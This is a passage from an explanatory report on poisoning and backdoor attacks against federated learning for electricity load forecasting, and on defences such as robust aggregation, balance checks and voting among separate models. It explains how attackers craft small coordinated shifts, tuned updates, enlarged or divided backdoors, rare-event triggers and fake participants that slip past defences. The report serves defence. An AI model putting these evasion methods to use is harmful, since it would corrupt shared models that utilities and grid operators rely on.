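The noise reduces accuracy far more when there are few participants. Suppose $\tau=0.2$ and the noise added to each parameter's total has a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten utilities, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.02 per parameter. Over 66,565 parameters, that makes a noise vector about 5.2 long. The mean of the clipped updates can be at most 0.2 long, so the noise overwhelms it. With 10,000 meters, the noise vector is only about 0.005 long. If the meters don't trust the server and each adds the full noise itself, the vector is about 0.5 long, which is again longer than the mean update can be. Lycklama and colleagues also consider noise added by each participant impractical in many situations.

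Adding noise to each update also makes contamination harder to filter out, because it scatters the honest updates more widely. Krum's guarantee, for example, holds only if honest updates are not too noisy.

Meijer and colleagues measured how well noise protects electricity data. The noise raised their own attack's error on the input readings from almost zero to 0.59, but the error of the attack that learns from example gradients was still only 0.22. They did not measure how much the noise would worsen forecasts. They note that earlier studies on protecting load profiles compared accuracy at different privacy levels but did not test any attacks. A utility therefore can't tell from either kind of study how much forecast accuracy it would lose by preventing a real reconstruction.

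The loss would probably be greatest for honest participants with unusual data. The winter-peaking utility described earlier needs a heating parameter of 0.02, and a single round in the ten-utility calculation adds noise of that size.

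## Which attacks still work against a defended scheme?

Every defence described so far assumes something about the attacker. For example, a median protects the model only if harmful updates are extreme, and a limit on the share of bad participants means little if one person can register a thousand participants. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found attacks that break most of these assumptions. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FLPoison to test 15 attacks against 17 defences.

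The experiments used classifiers trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, each with ten classes, with the data spread either evenly or unevenly among participants. Either 4 of 20 participants were bad or 24 of 50. The second case is an extreme test because Krum's guarantee, for example, covers at most 23 bad participants out of 50.

### Small shifts that hide among honest differences

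Most filters flag updates that lie far from the others. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that a group of malicious participants can do serious harm with updates that stay close to the honest ones. For each parameter, the group estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values. Its members all send $\mu+z\sigma$, where $z$ is small enough that some honest values lie further from $\mu$. They push in the same direction every round, so the small errors add up.

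In an earlier example, seven honest utilities sent values from 0.85 to 1.15 and three bad ones sent enormous numbers, which moved the median from 1.00 to 1.075. If the three send 1.10 instead, the median is still 1.075, but no value looks suspicious. A trimmed mean that removes three values from each end gives 1.06. The plain mean is 1.03, which is closer to 1.00 than either filter gets, because the low honest values still count in full.

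To control a median in this way, the group must be a large minority. With $n$ participants, $f$ of them bad, the largest usable $z$ satisfies

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. For 24 bad participants out of 50, $z$ is 1.43. (Baruch and colleagues give 1.75, because they divide by all 50 participants instead of the 26 honest ones. The formula above is the benchmark's version.) For three bad participants out of ten, $z$ is only 0.18, and for one or two there is no room at all.

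Krum is easier to defeat. If honest updates have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about $2d\sigma^2$. An update that differs from the mean by exactly $\sigma$ in every parameter is at about the same squared distance from each honest update. But it is at distance zero from the identical updates that other attackers send, so it gets the lowest score and Krum selects it.

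Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 participants, about 20% of them bad, and $z=1$. Accuracy on colour photographs fell by 28% with a plain mean, 45% with a trimmed mean and 66% with Krum, relative to 59.6% without an attack. With only 5% of participants bad, accuracy under Krum still fell by 33%. The plain mean lost the least accuracy in this test, but it is still unsafe because the attacker can use one extra participant to send a huge false update.

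If honest participants have similar data, the group can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its own members' data without seeing anyone else's updates.

One of the better defences, DnC, looks for coordination between participants. It takes a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and drops the updates that lie furthest out in that direction. A shift too small to notice in one parameter becomes visible when several participants make it in thousands of parameters at once. Averaged over all the false-update attacks in the benchmark, DnC kept accuracy on the digits at 83%, compared with 59% for a trimmed mean and 95% without an attack. Centred clipping, which was designed for attacks that build up over many rounds, kept it at 67%.

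### Updates tuned to the server's rule

An attacker who knows the server's rule can run it privately and search for the most harmful update that would pass. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treated this search as an optimisation problem for four robust rules. Their attacks substantially raised error rates on four real datasets. Against Krum, the attacker estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, then builds an update that moves every parameter the opposite way. The attacker shrinks this update until Krum would select it.

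A later attack, MinMax, needs no knowledge of the rule but does need to see the honest updates. It looks for the most harmful update $g'$ that is no further from any honest update than two honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert g'-g_i\rVert \le \max_{j,k}\lVert g_j-g_k\rVert$$

For the seven sound utilities above, the right-hand side is 0.30, so a bad value can't exceed 1.15. If the utility at 1.15 instead served a much hotter region and honestly sent 1.60, the right-hand side would be 0.75, and a bad value of 1.60 would also pass.

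The benchmark confirms that attacks can do much more damage when participants' data differ. Under MinSum, a variant that limits the sum of squared distances, accuracy on the digits averaged about 90% across the defences when the data were evenly spread and about 25% when they were not. Without an attack, accuracy was above 90% in both cases. The effect was much smaller on the photographs. Utilities differ in climate, customers and equipment, so results from evenly spread data probably understate their risk.

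An exact copy of an honest update is the hardest attack to filter out. A bad participant that always copies the same company gives that company more weight and the others less. This did little damage in the benchmark, lowering average accuracy by one percentage point on the digits and six on the photographs.

Fang and colleagues adapted two existing defences against poisoned data and found that one worked in some cases, but neither was sufficient in all. Keeping trusted data on the server works better, because an attacker cannot change the server's reference point by corrupting participants' updates. When participants sent false updates, FLTrust's accuracy averaged 92% on the digits and 72% on the photographs, close to the accuracy without an attack (95% and 71%). However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave the server data from the same distribution as the participants' data. Data from a utility's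 own tested meters would represent its partners' customers less well.

Tuning also takes computing power. The benchmark's version of the Krum attack took 97 times as long as normal training. A hijacked meter could hardly manage that, but an ordinary computer could. Attackers may not need to coordinate, since *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack on robust rules that works without collusion.

### Backdoors from enlarged or divided contributions

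The attacks above make the model worse for everyone, so somebody may notice. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged. In the version that *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced, the attacker trains a model $x$ that does its normal job and also contains the backdoor. The attacker then enlarges its difference from the shared model $w$ to cancel out the averaging:

$$u = \frac{n}{\eta}(x-w)$$

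Here $\eta$ is the server's step size, which is 1 for ordinary averaging, so with ten equally weighted participants the enlargement is tenfold. Late in training, when honest updates are small, this makes the new shared model almost exactly $x$. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers using this method achieved 50% success, whereas data poisoning alone needed 400.

Clipping stops attackers from gaining an advantage by enlarging their updates, but a larger group of attackers can succeed without enlarging them. In the benchmark, backdoors succeeded on 76% of targeted digits when the server clipped updates and on 77% when it used a plain mean. On the photographs, the figures were 55% and 58%.

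The small shifts described by Baruch and colleagues can also plant a backdoor. When 12 of 51 participants were malicious and used shifts of only 0.2 standard deviations, the model misread every digit that had a bright square in one corner, whether the server used a trimmed mean or Krum. Accuracy on normal digits fell by less than one percentage point. With a plain mean, the backdoor's success rate was 37%, but it rose to 100% in another run with larger shifts.

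*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides the trigger among the bad participants. Each trains on a different part, and the attacker later presents the whole trigger to the finished model. In a theft detector, for example, the trigger might be unusual consumption on three particular days, with each of three participants training on one day. Dividing the trigger should make the bad participants look less alike, which would help against filters that look for participants working together.

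In the benchmark, however, the undivided attack did better. Averaged over the defences, it succeeded on 73% of targeted digits and 74% of targeted photographs, compared with 40% and 63% for the divided attack. The undivided attack uses only poisoned data, with no false updates, so a participant that follows the training procedure exactly can get a backdoor past many defences if it has enough accomplices.

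FLAME was among the best defences. It groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, clips the updates in it to the median length and adds noise. It cut the average success rate of backdoors to 22% on the digits and 18% on the photographs. However, it can greatly reduce accuracy when participants' data differ. In one set of runs with photographs spread unevenly among participants, accuracy was 52% with FLAME and 45% with Krum, compared with 70% with median aggregation.

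### Backdoors that wait for a rare event

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tied backdoors to inputs that look easy but are unlikely to occur in training or test data. They planted them in models that classify images, recognise handwritten digits, predict text and analyse sentiment. For a utility, a rare input might be a heatwave, a hard freeze or a public holiday on an unusual weekday. Any of these could activate the backdoor without the attacker having to present the trigger.

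Tests of average accuracy are poor at revealing backdoors that affect only short periods, such as the two-hour backdoor that Sievers and colleagues tested. Suppose a load forecast is normally wrong by 3%, but a backdoor raises the error to 30% during one three-day heatwave a year. The annual average rises only to 3.2%, which is easily mistaken for ordinary variation between years. But the grid may have little spare capacity during the heatwave.

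Honest participants can't correct the model's behaviour in conditions they have never recorded. An attacker could therefore pose as the winter-peaking utility in the earlier example and supply a false heating parameter. A median that excluded it would also exclude accurate parameters from a real winter-peaking utility.

In the benchmark, backdoors tied to rare inputs succeeded on 60% of targeted digits and 41% of targeted photographs. Raising the share of malicious participants from 10% to 48% made little difference to their success on the digits, so a small group may be almost as dangerous as a large one. A related attack, Neurotoxin, changes only parameters that honest participants seldom update, so later rounds are less likely to overwrite the backdoor. In a load model, the seldom-updated parameters probably include those that matter only in extreme weather.

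A general defence against backdoors is unlikely soon. Wang and colleagues prove that a model robust to all backdoors would also have to be robust to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), which is a major unsolved problem. They also show that detecting a backdoor in a finished model is unlikely to be possible in a reasonable computing time. A utility can still test the model on past heatwaves and holidays held out of training, but this only covers conditions that somebody thought of. Attackers are also still finding new triggers. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), for example, proposes backdoors based on the meaning of an image.

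### Fake participants

A rule that tolerates a minority of bad participants assumes that each participant is a separate party. An attacker who can enrol fake participants can control any share of the federation. In a federation of 10,000 honest meters, 101 fake meters make up 1%, 2,500 make up 20% and just over 10,000 are a majority.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimate that a physical device such as a cheap phone costs about $25. At that price, the three groups would cost roughly $2,500, $62,500 and $250,000. Fakes that exist only as software would be far cheaper. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company facing large numbers of fake accounts should improve how it verifies devices before it uses federated learning at all. An electricity company is well placed to do this because it already has a serial number and a customer for every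 meter.

The FoolsGold defence gives less weight to participants whose updates have been very similar over many rounds, assuming that fakes controlled by one person behave alike. In the benchmark's backdoor tests on digits, it reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 48%, but average accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 90% for a plain mean. FoolsGold might also penalise genuine meters in a block of identical flats. If the server has trusted data, comparing updates with that data is a better defence because it does not depend on counting participants.

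### Attacks on the timing of training

Honest training gradually repairs the damage from a single false update, so an attacker gains most by sending it in the last round, when no repair follows. Suppose one false update moves the ten utilities' shared value from 1.0 to 1.5. If each later honest round removes 65% of the remaining error, as with ten local passes in an earlier calculation, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.18 after one round and to 0.003 after five. Zhang, Liu and colleagues add that random false updates are harder to recognise late in training, when honest updates also resemble random noise. The server can guard against late attacks by keeping the models from several recent rounds and testing them before it releases one.

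*Novel Stealth Communication Round Attack and Robust Incentivized Federated Averaging* (2025) describes Fed-CRA, an attack that makes a federated load forecaster need more training rounds without reducing its accuracy. Checking forecast errors would therefore not reveal it. The extra rounds add cost and delay, which matters when an operator needs the forecast by a fixed time each day. A record of how many rounds training normally takes would help to expose the attack. A fixed limit on rounds would contain the delay, but the operator might then have to use a model that has not finished training.

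### A compromised server

All these filters run on the server, so whoever controls it can switch them off or send out a model unrelated to anyone's updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone who can corrupt 10% or more of the participants, such as an insider at the company that makes an app, could probably control the server too. For utilities, the equivalent would be a meter manufacturer that also runs the federation.

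Lesaignoux and colleagues developed proofs that let participants check that the server applied its filter correctly. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) proposes removing the server. A company can also test each model it receives on its own recent records, which would catch a badly damaged model but probably not a backdoor that activates only during a heatwave.

### Which defences held up

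The table gives the benchmark's averages over all attacks of each type. The first two columns of figures show accuracy under false updates (higher is better), and the last two show how often backdoors succeeded (lower is better).

| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Backdoors, digits | Backdoors, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 55% |
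| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% | 9% |
| Norm clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Centred clipping | 67% | 62% | 74% | 60% |
| DnC | 83% | 70% | 53% | 18% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |

No rule did well in all four columns. FLTrust was the best against false updates, but nearly half of the backdoors in photographs still succeeded against it. Krum stopped most backdoors but was little better than a plain mean against false updates. The trimmed mean and both kinds of clipping gave almost no protection against backdoors.

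Simple attacks were also surprisingly effective. Random noise reduced average accuracy on the photographs from 71% to 50%, and reversed signs reduced it to 54%, about as much as the attack tuned to Krum (51%). Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to defences that look for unusual patterns but lack a robust statistic such as a median. When they raised the share of bad participants from 10% to 48%, accuracy under false updates fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC.

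These averages include cases with too many bad participants for a rule to work. With 24 of 50 participants bad, a trimmed mean that removes 24 values from each end keeps only two. Bucketing had the lowest accuracy under false updates, at 39% and 41%, but even 4 bad participants out of 20 exceed its limit when the server averages updates in pairs. The table therefore doesn't predict results for a utility that expects one bad company in twenty. The benchmark also covers only image classifiers, and nobody appears to have run a comparable test on load forecasts.

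Studies of single defences may be even less reliable. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 leading papers on defences. About 30% tested defences only on the MNIST digits, which are naturally resistant to poisoning, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

### How many participants could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues think most research exaggerates the danger by assuming that attackers control far too many participants. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for attacks that poison data, and 0.01% for attacks that send false updates, which require breaking into the device.

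They tested these shares with plain averaging, drawing 25 or 50 participants per round. The table shows the accuracies from their paper's introduction.

| Task | Participants | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% | False updates, 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Colour photographs | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

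Poisoned data did little harm, but false updates caused losses of up to ten percentage points. For the handwritten characters, a later part of the paper instead reports losses of about five points from poisoned data and two from false updates. Also, 0.01% of 1,000 or 5,000 participants is less than one, so only the first row represents a possible number of attackers, about three.

The scoring also favours the plain mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues report the best accuracy from any round, but they note that with plain averaging, one selected attacker is enough to stop all further learning. With 0.01% of participants compromised and 50 drawn per round, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200. In half of all runs, no attacker would be drawn in roughly the first 140 of the 500 rounds. Much of the reported accuracy may therefore come from rounds before the attack. A company would get that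 accuracy only if it kept its earlier models and had clean data to identify the best one.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of participants compromised, clipping, a trimmed mean and a variant of Krum kept the loss below one percentage point in most settings. Even after 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants sending false updates, the loss was less than five points with clipping and zero with the other two. Limiting how many records each participant may contribute also made poisoned data much less effective.

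These results concern attacks on overall accuracy. The paper's appendix acknowledges that simple label changes can still plant a backdoor despite the best defences.

The argument fits a federation of a million meters much better than one of twenty companies. One bad company in twenty is 5% of the participants, which is 50 times the limit for poisoned data and 500 times the limit for false updates. Since all twenty take part in every round, random selection gives no protection.

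Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a federation of 50 companies whose customers supplied the poisoned data. Plain averaging held up even when all the bad customers belonged to a few companies. They dismiss the threat of false updates because contracts bind the companies, professionals maintain their software, and an intruder would have to stay inside for a long time. But their simulation used classifiers, in which a wrong label can only do limited harm. In the load forecasts of Husnoo and colleagues, poisoned data at one participant in ten nearly doubled the error under plain averaging.

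### The attack on Polish energy sites

The Polish attack of 29 December 2025 is useful evidence of how many energy sites one attacker can reach, although it was not a poisoning attack. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the attack as purely destructive in purpose and compares it to arson. The attackers struck wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. According to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026), they failed to disrupt energy generation or distribution.

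Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that, according to the American cybersecurity agency, the attackers moved through the sites by using default passwords to reach operators' screens and the controllers that connect field equipment to the control centre. The agency warned that this weakness is not limited to particular manufacturers. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant through a private mobile network, a route not previously observed.

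Someone with such access could probably falsify a site's readings, and could send false updates if the same equipment also trained the model. If a hundred wind and solar farms had formed a federation, one attacker would have controlled about 30 of them on the same day, which is 300 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data. They assume that the attacker needs money and effort to compromise each extra device, but when sites share a default password, compromising another one takes very little of either.

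Shejwalkar and colleagues' doubts about long intrusions look weaker as well. CERT Polska reports that the attackers at the manufacturer changed the firewall's configuration to keep their access. But Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that anyone who controls that many devices has better uses for them than spoiling a model, and the attackers in Poland did choose to destroy equipment. The group's identity, which might indicate its future aims, is disputed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska attributes the attack to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos point to a different one.

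## What should utilities do besides, or instead of, federated learning?

Besides using robust aggregation to screen model updates, a utility can test the readings before any model trains on them. This is easier with electricity, gas and water than with most kinds of data because the quantities have to add up. For example, the energy entering a feeder (a line supplying a group of customers) must equal what those customers use plus losses.

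### Checking readings before training

The simplest check rejects physically impossible values. A home with a 100-ampere connection at 230 volts can draw at most 23 kW, or 552 kWh a day. The two inflated Irish readings described earlier would have cost €738 and €5,000, or about 2,100 and 14,000 kWh at 35 cents per kWh, so a range check would have stopped both. It would not stop a unit error that turns 9 kWh into 32, or a thief's meter that reads zero, because the meter in an empty house also reads zero.

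An energy-balance check compares the total reading of a group of meters with the reading of the meter upstream of them. Suppose a transformer feeds five homes and its meter records 10.3 kWh in one hour. If engineers expect 0.3 kWh of losses, the homes' meters should add up to 10.0 kWh.

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
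| C hides two-thirds of its use | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| C's hidden use appears on D's meter | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Every meter reads 20% high | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 |

When C hides its use, the check shows that 2 kWh are missing but not who took them. Readings from many hours can reveal who did. If C's meter always records a third of the true figure, the missing energy is always twice C's reading, and a week of hourly data would usually be enough to tell C apart from its neighbours. This doesn't work if C bypasses its meter completely, because a constant zero has no pattern to match.

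The last case resembles the firmware fault that distorted the median when it affected six of ten utilities. A balance check catches it by comparing the customers' meters with a different kind of meter, the one at the transformer, instead of with each other. This works only if the transformer meters don't have the same fault.

Several kinds of false data pass:

- **Shifted use:** If one home's consumption appears on a neighbour's meter, the total is still right. The neighbour's bill may be the only clue.
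- **Small thefts on large feeders:** If 200 homes use 100 kWh an hour and the estimate of losses is uncertain by 1 kWh, one home can hide its entire 0.5 kWh.
- **Clock errors:** A meter that runs an hour late upsets an hourly balance but not a daily one.
- **Wrong labels:** The balance can suggest where theft is happening, but it cannot confirm an inspector's record of who was honest.

Water companies can compare the flow into a district with the total from its customers' meters in the same way. If every customer used the same amount of water and a third of the meters read zero, a third of the water would seem to be missing. A burst pipe can cause the same gap, so somebody still has to find out whether the readings are wrong or water is leaking.

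### State estimation

State estimation extends the balance check to a whole network. The operator collects more measurements than there are unknown loads, then finds the loads $\hat{x}$ that fit them best by minimising

$$\lVert z - Hx\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ lists the measurements, $x$ lists the loads, and $H$ describes which loads each meter adds together. A large difference between a measurement and its fitted value suggests a bad meter.

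Suppose a substation supplies two areas with loads of 6 and 4 MW. Two meters measure the first area, one measures the second, and one measures the total, so the correct readings are 6, 6, 4 and 10. If the first meter fails and reads 9, the best fit to the four readings gives loads of 7.2 and 3.4 MW. The readings differ from this fit by 1.8, −1.2, 0.6 and −0.6, and the largest difference is at the faulty meter. Without that meter, the fit is 6 and 4 MW again.

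False readings that agree with each other can pass. If someone adds 3 MW to both meters in the first area and to the total, the readings are 9, 9, 4 and 13. They fit loads of 9 and 4 perfectly. In general, adding $Hc$ to the measurements shifts the estimated loads by $c$ and leaves the differences unchanged:

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The operator can limit this by securing a few well-chosen meters. If nobody can alter the total, the only consistent falsification moves load from one area to the other. If one meter in the first area is also secure, no consistent falsification is possible, because those two measurements determine both loads.

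Each company in a federation can run all these checks on its own data before training. But the server cannot verify that a company has run them, and they do not protect against a participant that sends a false update.

### Pooled training with rows that people can inspect

Pooling lets the trainer compare records from different companies. In Ireland, for example, a supplier that received inflated readings in March 2026 had no feeder measurements to check them against, but ESB Networks both collects the readings and runs the network. The network operator should therefore do the balance check, whether or not the suppliers later train a model together.

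NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes several ways to clean a training set in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. One method trains a model with and without a given record and drops the record if it lowers accuracy. The method works well when applied to whole companies in the earlier ten-utility example, where leaving out the faulty utility moves the estimate from 1.10 to the correct 1.00, while leaving out a sound one moves it to 1.11. The trainer needs some reliable test data to know which result is better. Testing a million records separately would take a million training runs, so a utility would probably test them in batches, such as all meters from one delivery.

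Cleaning works less well against small, careful changes. NIST reports that it works better against backdoors when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data. Attacks on a narrow subgroup of cases, such as one district on public holidays in a load model, are particularly hard to defend against, and NIST cites an impossibility result for them.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet by US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends removing suspicious records before every training run. It also recommends digital signatures and a permanent record of where data came from and who changed them. These measures reveal tampering with stored data, but a signature only shows that a reading has not changed since somebody signed it. If ESB Networks had signed its readings after the faulty upgrade, the inflated figures would have had valid signatures. Signatures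 made by the meters themselves would have exposed the change.

The sheet also gives a rule of thumb that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. This would mislead a utility quite often. The Irish fault began overnight but was an accident, and the attack by Baruch and colleagues works through small shifts that build up.

Waiting before training on new data could prevent more problems than a more sophisticated filter. NIST's examples of real poisoning include Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Google's spam filter, both of which kept learning from new input after release. NIST also cites research on intrusion detectors for industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent data because the plant changes. An attacker can use that retraining to make a corrupted sensor's signal look normal. A three-month wait before using new readings would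 have left time to correct the Irish figures. The drawback is that the model would respond later to real changes in demand.

### Training alone

Local-only training stops one utility's bad data from reaching another utility's model. In the ten-utility example, federation cut the faulty utility's error from 1.0 to 0.1 but raised the other nine utilities' errors from 0 to 0.1. The errors add up to 1.0 either way, but the squared errors add up to 1.0 with local training and 0.1 with federation. So if large errors do disproportionate harm, federation is better for the group, even though nine of the ten utilities would do better training alone.

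Those nine have perfect estimates, which real companies do not. Suppose each utility's own estimate has a typical random error of $s$. Averaging ten of them reduces the random part of the squared error to $s^2/10$ but adds a bias of 0.1 from the faulty member. A sound utility gains from joining only if

$$s^2 > \frac{s^2}{10} + 0.1^2$$

which means that $s$ must be greater than about 0.105. A company that can already estimate its load to within 5% should stay out of this federation, while one with a typical error of 20% should join despite the faulty member. The calculation assumes that all ten have the same true load. Differences between them would make joining less attractive.

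Training a model independently does not help a company whose own data are wrong, and it does not protect against a fault that companies share. If every Irish supplier had trained its own model on the inflated readings, each model would have learned the same error.

A company that joins a federation can also train its own local model. If the shared model suddenly does worse than the local one on recent verified readings, the company can use the local model while it looks for the reason. This costs little because the company already has the data and equipment.

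### Votes among separate models

Keeping data separate guarantees a limit on a bad record's influence if the models stay separate too. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training records into non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a majority vote on every new case. A bad record can affect only the model that trained on it. Averaging parameters has no such limit, because the result of each round becomes every participant's starting point for the next.

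Suppose eleven models judge whether a customer's meter readings are fraudulent, and they vote 8 to 3 that they are. If two of the eight had bad training data, the correct vote might have been 6 to 5, which is the same verdict. With three, it might have been 5 to 6. In general, if the winning answer has $N_1$ votes and the runner-up has $N_2$, then $f$ contaminated models cannot have changed the result as long as

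$$N_1 - N_2 > 2f$$

The factor of 2 is there because a changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. Each contaminated model has only one vote, however bad it is and whether it results from bad data or from a participant that made up its parameters.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger alone would not fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee means only that contamination did not change the result of the vote. The result can still be wrong if the uncontaminated models were wrong about the customer. A 6 to 5 vote has no protection, because one contaminated model could have decided it.

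Levine and Feizi assign records to parts with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the record itself, so adding one record does not move any others. In their tests, at least half of the predictions were guaranteed against more than 500 inserted images for handwritten digits, and against nine for small colour photographs.

The difference comes from how little data each model receives. The winner can withstand 500 changed votes only if it leads by more than 1,000, so there must be more than 1,000 models. The digit collection has 60,000 training images, which leaves fewer than 60 per model. That is apparently enough to learn to read digits reasonably well, but photographs are harder, so each model needs more images and there can be fewer models.

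Utilities would face the same limit. If a theft detector needs 1,000 inspected cases and the companies have 11,000, they can train eleven models on separate cases, and even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand only five bad records. That guarantee is very pessimistic for honest labelling mistakes, since one wrong label rarely ruins a model. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, no method can guarantee much more than voting among models that learn from as few records as possible.

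Two variations use the data better:

- **Separate labels, shared readings:** Levine and Feizi also let every model train on all the unlabelled data but only its own part of the labels. This suits theft detection, where readings are plentiful and inspections are rare. It protects only against wrong labels.
- **Finite Aggregation:** *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes smaller parts and uses each of them in several models. A bad part then affects a known group of models, and some of these may not have voted for the winner anyway, so the attacker has fewer votes to change.

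### Dividing the data by company

Dividing the records at random would be a mistake when one company has a fault, because its bad readings would end up in all eleven parts and contaminate every model. If each company trains its own model, a fault at one company affects only one vote, even if every record there is wrong. This still fails when most companies have some bad data, such as mislabelled thefts that nobody discovered.

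Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, combine voting with federated learning. They train many federated models, each with a different random group of participants, and let the models vote. Any model with a bad participant may be completely wrong, so the guarantee depends on how many models have none. If there are $n$ participants, $m$ of them bad, and $k$ in each group, the contaminated share is

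$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The winning answer is safe if its lead, as a share of all votes, is more than twice the contaminated share. The table shows the contaminated share for ten utilities when the server trains a model for every possible group.

| Utilities per model | Models | One bad utility | Two bad | Three bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 45 | 20% | 38% | 53% |
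| 3 | 120 | 30% | 53% | 71% |
| 5 | 252 | 50% | 78% | 92% |

Even a unanimous vote offers no guarantee once the contaminated share reaches half. Ten companies could therefore train in pairs and withstand two bad members, or train in threes and withstand one. Training in threes should give more accurate models because each model learns from more data.

The method fits large federations of meters better. If ten of 1,000 meters were bad and each model were trained on ten meters, about 10% of the models would be contaminated. There are far too many possible groups of ten to train a model on each, so the server would use a random sample of groups, and the guarantee would hold with high probability instead of certainty.

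### Medians of forecasts, and what voting costs

A load forecast is a number, so the companies would take the median instead of a vote. If at most five of eleven forecasts are contaminated, the median stays within the range of the uncontaminated ones, for the same reason as the medians of updates discussed earlier.

A median of the models' parameters keeps each parameter within the range of the honest models' values, but the resulting forecast can fall outside the range of their forecasts. Suppose three models each compute a weighted sum of three measurements, with weights of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If all the measurements are 1, every model forecasts 1. Taking the median of each weight gives (0, 0, 0), which forecasts 0.

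Voting reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data, and the losses from local-only training apply to every voter. The majority also outvotes honest companies with unusual customers, such as the winter-peaking utility, whose model would be the only one of ten to predict its extra demand on a freezing night. That company should use its own model or vote only with companies in similar climates.

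Combining predictions from several companies' models also creates a privacy risk. To get eleven predictions for one meter, a company must either send the customer's readings to ten others or obtain copies of their models, and a model can reveal information about its training data.

The table compares these measures on the cases used earlier, assuming that balance checks catch the faulty readings and that trainers discard them. In the middle column, a dishonest utility supplies the value 6.0 in whatever form the method accepts.

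| Method | One utility at 2.0 | One dishonest utility at 6.0 | Six utilities at 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federated averaging | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Federated averaging after local balance checks | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Pooled training with range and balance checks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Local-only, at a sound utility | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Local-only, at the bad utility or utilities | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1.20 |
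| Median of ten separate models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Pooled training looks best here, but it depends on companies reporting their supply measurements honestly. A dishonest company that also falsified its transformer readings could report 2.0, pass both checks, and move the pooled estimate to 1.1. Combining balance checks with a median would handle that case too, and companies can do this without pooling their records.

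### Finding the source and going back

Somebody will eventually miss a fault, so the utility needs a way to undo its effect. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which starts from an error in a finished model and traces it to the training records that caused it. If the data is pooled, an engineer can inspect those records. In a federation, the server can trace the error only to a participant, which must search its own data.

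Even that requires the server to have kept each participant's updates. It can then recombine a past round, leaving out each company in turn, and test the results on trusted data, as in the cleaning example above. Secure aggregation prevents this because the server receives only sums. Keeping the updates takes little storage for a small federation. An update for a network with 66,565 parameters is about 0.27 MB, so 1,000 rounds from ten companies need 2.7 GB. If 10,000 meters took part in every round, the total would be 2.7 TB, and the archive would be a privacy risk because updates can reveal household readings.

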